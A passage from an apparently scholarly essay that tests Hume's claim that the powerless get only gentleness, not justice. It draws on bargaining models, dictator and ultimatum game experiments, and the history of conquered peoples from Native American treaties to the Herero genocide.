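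Michael Ridge, in *David Hume, Paternalist* (2010), objected to the gentle treatment itself. As Zagorac recounts his example, travellers in an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The travellers can move them to another planet where they would live just as well. The beings understand the danger but refuse to go, so the travellers move them by force, believing that they are doing good. On Hume's account, the virtue of humanity supports the rescue, and justice gives the travellers no reason to respect the refusal because the beings have no rights.

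One answer to Ridge is that Hume's creatures cannot feel "the pain of dependence", the unease of depending completely on someone more powerful. They would not feel wronged by someone managing their lives, so paternalism toward them would be unobjectionable. But Baier reads the same passage as describing creatures that resent their inferior status and can do nothing about it, which fits Hume's words about provocation more naturally. The answer also makes the thought experiment much less relevant to humans. Slaves, prisoners and many disabled people feel the pain of dependence, so the answer would not justify managing their lives against their will.

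### Vanderschraaf's rule for the helpless

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf tries to include the powerless without giving up mutual advantage. He argues that a system of rules can benefit everyone who contributes without denying its benefits to those who cannot contribute. Eriksson sets out the model behind this claim, which Vanderschraaf developed further in *Strategic Justice* (2019).

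Members of a community meet repeatedly in pairs, with no known last round. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much to offer the other member, the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, which leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient has to take whatever the provider gives. Economists call the first case an ultimatum game and the second a dictator game. Roles change at random, so a provider in one round may be helpless in another.

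The rule requires providers to offer half to anyone innocent, including the helpless, and nothing to anyone guilty. A provider who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Active recipients must accept offers from innocent providers and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. A provider who keeps everything when paired with a helpless person therefore gains in that round but loses in later ones. When she becomes a recipient, nobody shares with her, and when she provides again, active recipients destroy what she has made. Third parties thus protect the helpless, who cannot retaliate themselves, and this works even if every member is selfish.

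It also benefits the members, because they will sometimes be helpless themselves. Vanderschraaf considered a provider who only ever meets inactive recipients and so gives half away every time. According to Eriksson, she still gains from the rule if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. A simplified case gives the same number. Suppose that she is a provider whenever she is not inactive, and that half a good is worth 0.7071 (the square root of one half) as much to her as a whole one, because the first few mouthfuls matter most. If nobody shares with the helpless, she has a whole good for a fraction 1 − *p* of the time and nothing for the fraction *p* when she is inactive. If everybody shares, she always has half. Sharing is better for her if

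0.7071 > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* must be more than 0.2929.

Eriksson accepts that this gives selfish people a reason to share with those who are temporarily helpless. But the selfish would do even better with a rule that excludes anyone who will always be helpless, and those people are usually easy to identify.

A simpler game of Sugden's shows how tempting it is to exclude people who cannot contribute. He based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for a sick workmate. Suppose a group has eleven members, two of whom can never pay, and one member chosen at random falls sick each week. A contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. Over eleven weeks, an able member falls sick once on average. She collects from the eight other able members, which is worth 24 to her, and pays 10 for the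 others, so she gains 14. If the group excludes the two who cannot pay, she still collects 24 but pays only 8, so she gains 16. Excluding them therefore gains her only 2 more, while a fund that includes them already leaves her 14 better off than having no fund.

Eriksson finds nothing in Vanderschraaf's assumptions to explain why selfish people would adopt the more generous rule. She argues that saying people need to contribute only if they can brings in a moral principle from outside. Vanderschraaf objected when Gauthier did something similar with property rights.

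Sugden thinks humanity is the missing motive. Once workers have set up a fund that insures all of them, it would be inhumane to turn away a fellow worker who can't pay through no fault of his own. The members therefore treat him as always in good standing, even though he doesn't pay. Anyone who then refuses to contribute for him loses her own claim to help, so members have a selfish reason to keep following the rule. Fairly weak sympathy could be enough to start such a rule, even if it would never have persuaded each member to give every week. The arrangement remains fragile, because the able members would all gain slightly if they agreed to change it.

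Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints that critics often conflate: that mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable, that it does not *guarantee* their protection, and that it *probably* will not protect them. Vanderschraaf answers the first with his model. Van Schoelandt concedes that no mutual-advantage theory can guarantee protection, but thinks critics should not demand a guarantee. Whether protection is likely depends on how real societies behave.

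Eriksson offers one reason to think it might be. During human evolution, working out who would never recover may have used more resources than it saved, so people may have evolved a general inclination to share with the helpless. Vanderschraaf has the opposite worry, that his own theory includes too much. If those who cannot contribute still qualify, embryos and some animals might too.

### What Hume predicted and what would refute it

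Hume makes both a moral claim and a factual one in this passage. The moral claim is that the strong owe the powerless gentle treatment but not justice. Evidence of how people have behaved can't refute this, though other moral arguments might. Brian Barry pointed out that humans would fit Hume's description if they met a species with much more advanced technology. Anyone who accepts the moral claim must accept that such a species could take everything humans own without injustice.

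Hume predicts that when one side cannot hit back, it will keep its possessions only by the stronger side's permission, and "compassion and kindness" will be the only check on how the stronger side behaves. Some of the powerless may live comfortably on these terms, but none will have secure rights.

Hume did not predict that the strong would be kind, and his examples suggest that he had little reason to. In one, Europeans in America abandoned humanity as well as justice. Pomona College course notes also cite his essay on the populousness of ancient nations (1752), where he remarked on "the little humanity" commonly found in people who have ruled over slaves since childhood. If he was right, absolute power weakens people's humanity, the one feeling that is supposed to restrain how they use that power.

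Cruelty to the powerless is therefore compatible with the prediction, and so is affection for a pet, because the owner can withdraw it. The prediction would be wrong if people who could neither retaliate nor offer anything useful had rights that others could not override at will. Three conditions would make the evidence against it strong. Courts or officials would have to enforce the rights against individuals who would profit from breaking them. Those who secured the rights for the weaker party would have to have acted mainly from care, not because they needed that party or feared disorder. And the rights would have to last once they became hard to uphold, since people have little reason to repeal a law that barely burdens them.

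A defender of Hume could reply that such rights are only a more elaborate form of permission, because the strong could still repeal them together. But that reply would make the prediction impossible to refute. It also treats the strong as a single party, when Hume's own account of women depends on divisions among men. If some of the strong care enough to bind the rest by law, as supporters of disability rights laws have tried to do, a powerless person may be safe even from people who feel no kindness toward her.

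If Hume is right, a group's rights should rise and fall with its power. The group would get better terms after it acquired weapons or allies and lose them after a defeat, even though its members were just as deserving as before. Laws passed out of compassion would also tend to exempt whatever the stronger party most wanted to keep doing.

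## Experiments in which the weaker party cannot punish

Experimenters can use the two games in Vanderschraaf's model to change one side's power while keeping everything else the same, which seldom happens in history. In both games, a proposer divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient, usually a stranger. The dictator game gives the recipient no say in the split, while the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze devised in 1982, lets the recipient reject it and leave both players with nothing.

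If both players in an ultimatum game cared only about money, the recipient would accept a single cent and the proposer would offer no more. But proposers often offer half. In 2004, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled results from many ultimatum games and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and recipients turned down about 16% of offers.

An equal offer may come from fairness or from fear that the recipient will refuse anything less. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse, with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot. If fairness alone explained the offers, proposers would give just as much in both. With real money, offers differed significantly between the games. Dictators gave only about a fifth on average, and doubling the sum did not change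 the result. When nobody was paid, the ultimatum results varied from one session to the next, which is a reason to distrust what people say they would do with imaginary money.

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the evidence from more than a hundred published dictator experiments. Dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, and 36% of them gave nothing. Those who gave anything therefore gave an average of about 44%, close to an equal split.

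The difference between the two averages, about 12 percentage points, is only a rough estimate of how much proposers give because the recipient can retaliate, since different people in different places played the two games. The remaining 28% cannot come from fear of the recipient. It may come from care, habit, or a wish to look decent in front of the experimenter, so an ordinary dictator game doesn't fully meet the test for care, in which the giver gains nothing.

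Recipients' willingness to refuse an offer varies from place to place. Henrich and Henrich found in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most people in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of zero, and that villagers were much less willing to punish than American students. Proposers in the villages still made substantial offers. Fear of refusal can hardly explain this, although neighbours in a small village have many other ways to make a stingy person's life unpleasant.

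### Weakening the veto

The two games are extremes, since the recipient can destroy everything in one and nothing in the other. Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and fairness in a modified ultimatum game*, filled in the range between them. In his version, a refusal multiplies both players' shares by a factor δ between 0 and 1. Suppose that the proposer has 10 units, keeps 8 and offers 2. If the recipient refuses, they end up with the following amounts:

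| δ | Proposer gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |

With δ = 0 this is the ultimatum game, and with δ = 1 it is the dictator game, because refusing changes nothing. In between, if the recipient refuses, the proposer loses 8(1 − δ) and the recipient loses 2(1 − δ). The recipient always gives up one unit to destroy four of the proposer's, so raising δ reduces the harm he can do without making each unit of harm more expensive. This makes 1 − δ resemble γ, the damage that the stronger party has to fear in Mohseni's model.

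A recipient who wanted only money would accept the 2 units at any δ below 1, because 2 is more than the 2δ he would get by refusing. Standard game theory therefore predicts that changing δ will make no difference to the offers. But real recipients get angry, and a proposer has to allow for that. Suppose she is certain that the recipient will refuse 2 and accept 5. The equal split gives her 5 and the low offer gives her 8δ, so the low offer is better for her whenever δ is more than 0.625. At δ = 0.9, she gets 7.2 from the low offer even though he refuses it.

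Suleiman found that offers tended to fall as δ rose, and that both sides' expectations changed. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) asked whether everyone reacts this way. They first had students at Leiden University make nine choices between payoffs for themselves and a stranger, such as 500 points each or 560 for themselves and 300 for the other. From these choices, they classified 89 students as prosocial and 71 as mainly self-interested. Each student then divided 100 chips, worth about four dollars in total, with δ set at either 0 or 0.9.

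The average offer fell from 47.3 chips to 38.7 when the recipient lost most of his power. Most of the drop came from the self-interested students, whose offers fell from 45.8 to 31.7. The prosocial students' offers fell from 48.4 to 44.8, a difference that could be due to chance. When the recipient could retaliate fully, the two groups made nearly the same offers, so nobody could have told from the offers which students were prosocial. The self-interested students expected a weak recipient to be unhappy with their offer and made it anyway.

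The equal-power hypothesis fits the self-interested students well but the prosocial ones poorly. A weaker party that can no longer retaliate may therefore do nearly as well as before or much worse, depending on who is in charge.

People can also gain power by acting together, as Boehm's foragers did. In an ultimatum game study published in 2025, the experimenters varied how easily recipients could combine against the proposer. Proposers divided resources more equally from the start when joint action was easy or moderately easy than when it was hard or impossible. When it was hard, recipients came to accept unequal offers as the game went on, which a stronger party could easily mistake for contentment.

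### The advantage of having no power at all

A recipient can be weak because he lacks information. Van Dijk and Vermunt (2000), in *Strategy and fairness in social decision making*, had people divide 100 chips that were worth twice as much money to the allocator (their name for the proposer) as to the recipient. When the recipient knew this, allocators often offered him two thirds of the chips, which gave both the same amount of money. When he did not know, they offered less, since an equal split of the chips would look fair to him and he would probably accept it.

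The study, subtitled *Sometimes it pays to be powerless*, also included a dictator version, in which the recipient could not refuse any offer. Allocators in that version did not exploit the recipient's ignorance in this way, so a recipient who could be fooled was better off without a veto.

*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf and colleagues, 2008) reports a modified ultimatum game in which allocators lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but offered more to recipients who could do them no damage than to those who could do a little.

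They attribute this to a change in how the allocator sees the situation. As long as the recipient can refuse, the allocator treats him as an opponent and tries to work out how little he will accept. As the recipient's veto weakens, he has to accept worse offers, so the allocator offers less. Once he has no veto, the allocator stops treating him as an opponent and begins to feel responsible for him, because the allocator alone decides what he gets.

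The recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less and thought they would earn more with it, especially when the alternative was having none. Judging by Forsythe and colleagues' results, they were right to want a full veto. Their only mistake was to prefer a weak veto to none.

The finding contradicts the simplest form of the equal-power hypothesis, in which treatment gets steadily worse as the power to retaliate declines. It does not show that the powerless do well in absolute terms. Engel's dictators gave 28% on average, less than the 39% that the Leiden students gave to recipients with a weak veto, so the advantage of powerlessness appears only when the same experimenters compare both conditions in similar people. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Handgraaf and colleagues found that feelings of responsibility statistically accounted for the higher offers, but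 people may report feeling responsible because they have just been generous. Participants whose only decision is how much to give a helpless stranger can also guess what a nice answer would be.

Empathy for the recipient may not be enough to make dictators more generous. In one experiment, dictators chose between keeping 8 out of 10 euros and splitting the money equally. Researchers made them feel more empathy for the recipient, but this did not change how they divided the money. If a sense of responsibility does raise offers, it is probably something other than momentary sympathy.

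Responsibility also depends on what people think of the recipient. Van Doesum, van Lange and colleagues (2022) report in *People from lower social classes elicit greater prosociality* that people are more considerate to those of lower social class, and that compassion and judgments about who deserves help both matter. *Emphatic Responsiveness* describes an experiment in which donors gave money to real welfare recipients after learning different things about the recipients' attitude to work. Donors with strongly humanitarian and egalitarian views gave a median of 5 dollars to someone who seemed industrious and 1 dollar to someone who seemed lazy. Other donors gave a median of 1 dollar to both. A bad impression thus reduced help most among the most caring donors.

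### How easily the giving disappears

Dictators give less when nobody can find out what they did. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues used a double-blind procedure with sealed envelopes, so that even the experimenter could not link a decision to a person. About two thirds of dictators gave nothing. In 2002, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren also made dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions. 92% gave nothing when they had 10 dollars to divide and 97% when they had 40, and nobody gave more than a fifth.

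At the other extreme, *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (Buchanan, 2017) describes a classroom experiment by Frey and Bohnet in which the players could identify each other. The average gift rose to half the money. But the students would keep seeing one another in class, so a recipient who seemed powerless in the game could still snub a stingy dictator or tell everyone else about her.

Dictators' choices are harder to interpret when they have earned the money. Someone who keeps wages that a stranger did nothing to produce isn't obviously treating the stranger badly, and most people routinely do the same. Experiments that let dictators make the recipient worse off are more informative.

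In 2007 the economist John List tested whether dictators still give when they can also take. He gave each player 5 dollars and the dictator another 5 to share if she liked. About 71% of dictators shared something. When he also let them take up to 1 dollar from the recipient, about 35% gave anything. When they could take all 5, about 10% gave and most took. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, likewise found that people who would have given money in the usual game took it when the rules allowed this. Engel's meta-analysis had found no significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed his data, corrected his coding of these experiments, and found that the option reduced giving substantially.

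Many dictators seem to have chosen whatever looked respectable among the options they were given. Giving nothing is the meanest choice when the game only allows gifts, but it looks restrained when the game also allows taking money from the stranger. If dictators had simply wanted the stranger to have a certain amount, the option to take money would have made no difference to those who did not want to use it.

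List ran one more version, in which both players had worked for their money. About two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took, so most recipients kept earnings they could not defend. Hume predicted that the powerless would keep their possessions only by permission, as these recipients did, but he gave compassion as the only reason anyone would grant it. These dictators seem to have been following a rule about property rather than acting from compassion. They had presumably learned the rule in a society that punishes thieves.

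Some people also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let dictators choose between 6 dollars for themselves and 1 for the recipient, or 5 dollars each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the dictators still got 6 dollars from one option and 5 from the other, but didn't know which option was better for the recipient. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, only about 38% of dictators chose the equal split.

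Later studies have supported this result. In a meta-analysis covering more than 6,000 people, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found that about 40% avoided free information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information, so some people who would not knowingly hurt a stranger for a small gain will do so if they can avoid finding out.

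Winking and Mizer ran the dictator game outside the laboratory in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013). At bus stops in Las Vegas, an actor gave people 20 dollars in casino chips, saying he was in a hurry to leave town and had no time to cash them. Nobody shared any chips with a second actor who stood nearby, even when the first had suggested that they could. But people who knew they were taking part in an experiment gave about as much as dictators do in laboratories.

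People also show care outside laboratories. The man at the bus stop had not asked for anything and didn't look as if he needed it, and few people would think it unkind to keep a gift. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by contrast, keeping the money would hurt someone. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 apparently lost wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and other places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owners of about 40% of the wallets without money and about 51% of those with money, even though the owner was a stranger who would almost certainly never know who had kept his cash. The paper attributes the result partly to concern for the owner and partly to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves.

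### What power does to those who hold it

Hume thought that people who had ruled over slaves since childhood lost much of their humanity. If power changes people in this way, researchers will underestimate how badly the powerful behave when they study a game that gives an ordinary student control over ten dollars for five minutes.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, appointed some participants as leaders who decided what everyone in a small group would earn. A leader could benefit the group, or take a larger payment for himself that cost the others more than he gained. The experimenters varied leaders' power by changing how many followers a leader had and how many ways of enriching himself he could choose from. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders with more followers behaved more selfishly, and so did leaders with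 more options.

The second experiment followed 240 people over repeated decisions. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Leaders were most selfish when they had both a lot of power and high natural testosterone. One study of this size is not enough to establish the testosterone result. The effect of power is easier to trust because the experimenters assigned power at random.

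Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *Power, distress, and compassion*, had pairs of people tell each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a higher sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion. They could read the speaker's emotions as well as other listeners could, and the researchers concluded that they were less interested in forming a relationship. But the researchers measured people's existing sense of power rather than creating it, so another trait, such as toughness, might explain both the sense of power and the weaker compassion.

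Several famous results about power have failed to replicate. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that people who held an expansive pose for two minutes had higher testosterone and took more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people and found neither effect, though people who held the pose did report feeling more powerful. Carney later said that she no longer believed in the effect. Many experiments on power also lack a neutral group. They compare only people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, so their results don't show whether power made the first group selfish or powerlessness made the second group careful.

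In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners, and stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. In 2019 Le Texier used the project's archives to show that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. This undermines the claim, made in textbooks for decades, that the experiment proved power alone makes ordinary people cruel. When Haslam and Reicher ran a different mock prison for the BBC in 2001, the guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

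The idea that power corrupts therefore has some support from experiments in which people actually control other people's money, but much less from experiments that only make them feel powerful.

### Small stakes between strangers

Four dollars' worth of chips is a much smaller stake than a conquered province, but even very small costs affect how people treat others. Engel and Van Lange (2021), in *Social mindfulness is normative when costs are low, but rapidly declines*, studied kindnesses that cost almost nothing, such as leaving the last item of one kind so that another person still has a choice. People did this 60 to 70% of the time. When the cost rose slightly, the vast majority stopped.

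Larger stakes also weaken the recipient's veto. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues let villagers in north-east India divide sums worth up to 1,600 hours of work. Proposers offered a smaller share of the largest sums, and almost nobody refused. A poor person who would have to give up months of wages to reject an insulting offer has no practical veto. Many weak parties outside the laboratory are in this position, which is a reason to expect them to get less than the 40% typical of ultimatum games.

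Dictator games also leave out much that makes people behave better. The recipient is usually an anonymous student who isn't in need and loses nothing if the dictator keeps everything. How people treat this stranger is a poor guide to how they would treat their mother or a hungry child. Even an experiment in which people could earn money by letting a mouse die had more serious stakes than most dictator games.

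Conquest differs from a dictator game in other ways too. Soldiers act on orders, against people their commanders describe as enemies, and may be punished by their own side if they hold back. Farming differs too, because a farmer has a mortgage and competitors. His customers never see the animals, much like the dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment who chose not to click a button that would have shown them how their choice affected the other player.

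The games are most useful as evidence of cause and effect. Because experimenters assign the veto at random, they can say that weakening it lowers offers with more confidence than a historian could make a similar claim about a treaty. They cannot say how large the effect would be where the stakes are land or lives. Both players in a dictator game also live under the same law. The recipient cannot stop the dictator from keeping the ten dollars, but the law protects him from being locked in a room and made to work for her. People who lost a war often had no court where they could complain about the winners.

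## Conquered peoples and the terms they were given

The newly independent United States had little money, hardly any army, and Native American neighbours who could do it serious damage. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that a war with them was too serious to risk for a few settlers who had intruded on their land. He thought it would be "more just and less expensive" to send troops against the settlers. A century later the government had taken most of the land. It recorded its demands in hundreds of treaties, so historians can check whether the terms got worse as the balance of power shifted.

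### Bargaining and seizure

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled each land dispute as a choice between fighting and negotiating. Neither side in the model cares about the other. As Benson (2006) explains in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, each side estimates what it would have after a fight, minus its losses, and rejects any agreement that would leave it with less. If both put the same value on the land, one side's gain is the other's loss and the land cancels out. An agreement can then benefit both sides if

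*F* > *N*

where *F* is the combined cost of fighting and *N* is the combined cost of negotiating.

Suppose that settlers and a tribe both want a valley worth 100, and that negotiating would cost them 15 in total. If they fight, the settlers expect to win 60 and the tribe to keep 40, at a cost of 30 each. Fighting would cost 60 in total, so they negotiate. Then the government sends soldiers. The settlers now expect to win 95 and the tribe to keep 5, at a cost of 5 each. Fighting would now cost only 10 in total, less than negotiating, so the settlers seize the valley.

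Free negotiation would keep the peace but would not save the tribe. Before the soldiers came, the settlers would have accepted anything above 30 out of 100, so the tribe might have kept up to 70. Afterwards, the settlers would accept nothing below 90, which would leave the tribe with at most 10.

The history roughly follows this pattern. According to Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of Anderson and McChesney's work, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. In the journalist John Tierney's account of the same data, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. That last change is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871.

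Anderson and McChesney thought that buying land had become harder for settlers and fighting for it cheaper. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes farmed land with boundaries their neighbours recognised, whereas Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it harder to establish who could sell what. Settlers had previously fought for themselves or relied on local militias, but once the country had a standing army, taxpayers bore much of the cost.

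Clear land rights did not protect the Cherokee from removal. They had farms, a written constitution and an 1832 Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But Georgians wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there. Federal officials signed a treaty with a minority faction in 1835, and the Army marched most of the others west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. In Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, most Native people refused to leave, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 went west.

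The evidence on the Army is mixed. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) studied the years 1869 to 1890 and found that the Army's size had no significant effect on the chance of a conflict, but that immigration combined with railway access raised that chance by about 46 percent. The country had a permanent army throughout those years, so the study cannot show the effect of having one. Railways and new settlements also made it easier to supply troops, which fits the idea that fighting becomes more common when it is easier.

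For *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) assembled records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts, and violent deaths stopped when state institutions arrived. These findings cast doubt on the idea that the state caused most of the violence. Fewer people died when the tribe had military strength and a strong hierarchy, as the equal-power hypothesis would predict. The end of the killing does not show that the tribes then got good terms.

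### What the treaties demanded

The political scientist Arthur Spirling measured the terms in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He digitised almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911, including agreements that never took effect and the statutes and executive orders that replaced treaties. American Indian magazine's *1871* puts the number of ratified treaties at about 368. Spirling used software to compare the documents' wording and place them on the single scale that best captured their differences. He used well-known examples to interpret the scale as running from conciliatory agreements to ones that took land and resources on harsh terms.

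Agreements between the United States and American Indians became harsher on average from the 1820s on. The reform of 1871, which took treaty-making away from the president, made little difference. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling concluded that when one side has overwhelming power, institutional arrangements hardly affect what the weaker side gets.

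The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains gives a similar account. The colonising powers at first made treaties with the Indians because they could not defeat them. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and tribes under pressure from settlers and poverty rarely had any choice but to sell. Officials often obtained their consent by fraud or duress. The Independent Institute, a libertarian research group, cites Anderson and McChesney in putting the total paid for Indian lands by the twentieth century at some $800 million, but the payments are little evidence that the tribes could have refused to sell.

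Spirling's scale measures only written terms, and a harsh agreement that the government honoured could be better treatment than a generous one that it broke. Demand for land also grew with American power, so the timing alone cannot show how much each affected the terms.

The Lakota Sioux experienced both changes within a decade. They and their allies fought the Army over the Bozeman Trail, which settlers used to cross their land. The peace treaty of 1868 recognised their control of their reservation. Del Angel and colleagues point out that the government gave way partly because new railways had made the trail unnecessary. Then prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, inside the reservation. The Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force in 1876 but could not win the war, and they surrendered the hills the following year. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which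 the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

### Conquests that destroyed a people

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing that they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived with guns, clubs and axes, after wars with better-armed neighbours had driven them from their land. Some younger Moriori wanted to fight, but a council decided to keep Nunuku's law and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. Of roughly 1,700 Moriori alive in 1835, only 101 remained in 1862. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but its officials did not free the slaves until 1863.

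Nunuku's law had helped keep the peace among people who all accepted it and could all hurt one another, but it gave them no protection against armed outsiders who did not. Moriori and Māori descend from the same Polynesian settlers, so racial difference does not explain the cruelty.

The United States took California from Mexico in 1848, and gold began to draw a rush of settlers that year. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1873. He documented between 9,492 and 16,094 killings of Native people by soldiers, militias and settlers. The state paid for militia expeditions, and an 1850 law allowed settlers to make Native people work for them.

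Federal negotiators signed 18 treaties that would have left more than 100 Native nations in California about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret. Senator Weller of California argued that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole Army could not keep miners off it. The government thus claimed it lacked the power to protect Native people from settlers, even as it used its power to take their land.

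The Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rebelled in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred settlers. Germany sent about 14,000 troops, who defeated the Herero at Waterberg in August and drove them into the desert. In October General Lothar von Trotha ordered his men to shoot any Herero man they found inside the colony and to drive women and children away with gunfire. Berlin cancelled the order in December, but the army then put the survivors into camps, along with prisoners from the Nama people, who had also rebelled. Nearly half the prisoners died. By common estimates, about 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama died between 1904 and 1908.

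Governor Theodor Leutwein had opposed exterminating the Herero, partly because the colony needed them as workers and cattle herders. He was right about the economics, but Berlin had given command of the war to Trotha. The Herero were strong enough to frighten the colonists but not to deter the army, so their retaliation brought a much larger force against them. In the ultimatum games described earlier, a weak veto could also be worse than none. Submission might not have saved the Herero either, since the Moriori did not fight back and the invaders still destroyed them.

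### Deaths from disease and deaths from policy

Disease killed far more people in the Americas than soldiers did. By one estimate, about 60 million people lived there in 1492, and the population fell by about 90% over the next century, largely because of smallpox, measles and other infections from Europe. Spreading a disease unknowingly is not a choice about how to treat the weak, so these deaths are poor evidence for the equal-power hypothesis, even though they widened the power gap.

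On Hispaniola, the first large Spanish colony, the timing of events helps to separate the effects of forced labour from those of smallpox. A Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 Native people, four years before smallpox reached the island at the end of 1518. Colonists had been forcing them to mine gold, which took them away from their fields. Other infections may have arrived earlier, and estimates of the population in 1492 run from tens of thousands to millions, so nobody knows how many deaths forced labour caused.

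In California the documented killings equal between 8% and 13% of the fall in population. Disease and hunger account for much of the rest, but some of those deaths also resulted from policy. People whom settlers had driven from their food supplies were more likely to die of an infection. In the Namibian camps there was almost no distinction between deaths from disease and deaths from policy. The army decided where prisoners lived, how hard they worked and what they ate, so its policy was also responsible when a prisoner died of typhoid.

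### Valladolid and the Spanish laws

Some of the conquerors objected. The priest Bartolomé de las Casas held an *encomienda*, a grant of Native people's labour and tribute, but gave it up and spent the rest of his life campaigning for them. Partly at his urging, the Spanish king Charles V issued the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of Native Americans and prevented colonists from leaving encomiendas to their heirs. Colonists in Peru revolted and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws. By then Charles had withdrawn the inheritance rule, but he kept the ban on slavery.

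In 1550 Charles V of Spain ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and officials met at Valladolid to consider whether such conquests were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that Native Americans were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense, and that war would save innocent people from human sacrifice. Bartolomé de las Casas replied that Native Americans were rational people with governments of their own, and that Christians should convert them only by persuasion. The panel reached no known verdict, and conquests later resumed. An ordinance of 1573 replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification".

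Officials did enforce some of the protections. They freed several thousand slaves in Mexico. From 1592 to 1820, a special court in Mexico City heard complaints from Native people, who funded it through a small annual levy. But colonists still obtained labour through debt and official drafts. From the 1570s, the draft for the silver mines at Potosí took about 13,000 men a year.

Las Casas passes the test for care, because he gave up an income and made powerful enemies. The crown's motives were more mixed, since it wanted tribute from living subjects and feared that the colonists would become a hereditary nobility it could not control. The court still counts against Hume's prediction that the powerless will have no secure rights, because for more than two centuries it let a conquered people sue their conquerors. But its protection was weakest where the crown most wanted something, as at Potosí.

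The Mapuche of southern Chile did better by fighting, though they suffered heavily for it. They repeatedly defeated Spanish armies, and in 1608 the crown let colonists enslave Mapuche captives, despite the general ban on enslaving Indigenous people. In 1641 the governor made a treaty that recognised their independence south of the Biobío River. They remained largely independent until Chile conquered them in the later nineteenth century.

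### Peoples whom governments leave alone

Brazil now tries to avoid contact with isolated peoples, though it could reach them easily. Its indigenous affairs agency, Funai, lists 114 reports of such groups and has confirmed 28 of them. Until 1987 its agents sought out isolated groups, often to clear the way for roads, and many of the people they met died of influenza and measles. Since then Funai's policy has been to look for traces of a group, close off its land and leave the group alone unless its survival is at stake.

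For more than twenty years, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency protected about 8,000 hectares in Rondônia for a single man. Gunmen had killed the rest of his people, probably on behalf of ranchers, and he refused all contact until he died in 2022. He had a bow but could not threaten Brazil, and he supplied nothing that anyone wanted. Its protection of him is strong evidence that some officials acted from care. Other Brazilians wanted the land, and ranchers claimed it after his death.

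Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries in October 2025. It warned that half of them could disappear within ten years if governments and companies did not act, and named logging as a threat to nearly 65%. Their land rights in Brazil are also in dispute. A 2023 law limited indigenous land claims to areas that people occupied or were contesting in October 1988, which is particularly hard to prove for uncontacted groups. In December 2025 the Senate voted to put this limit into the constitution, and the Supreme Court ruled against the limit that month.

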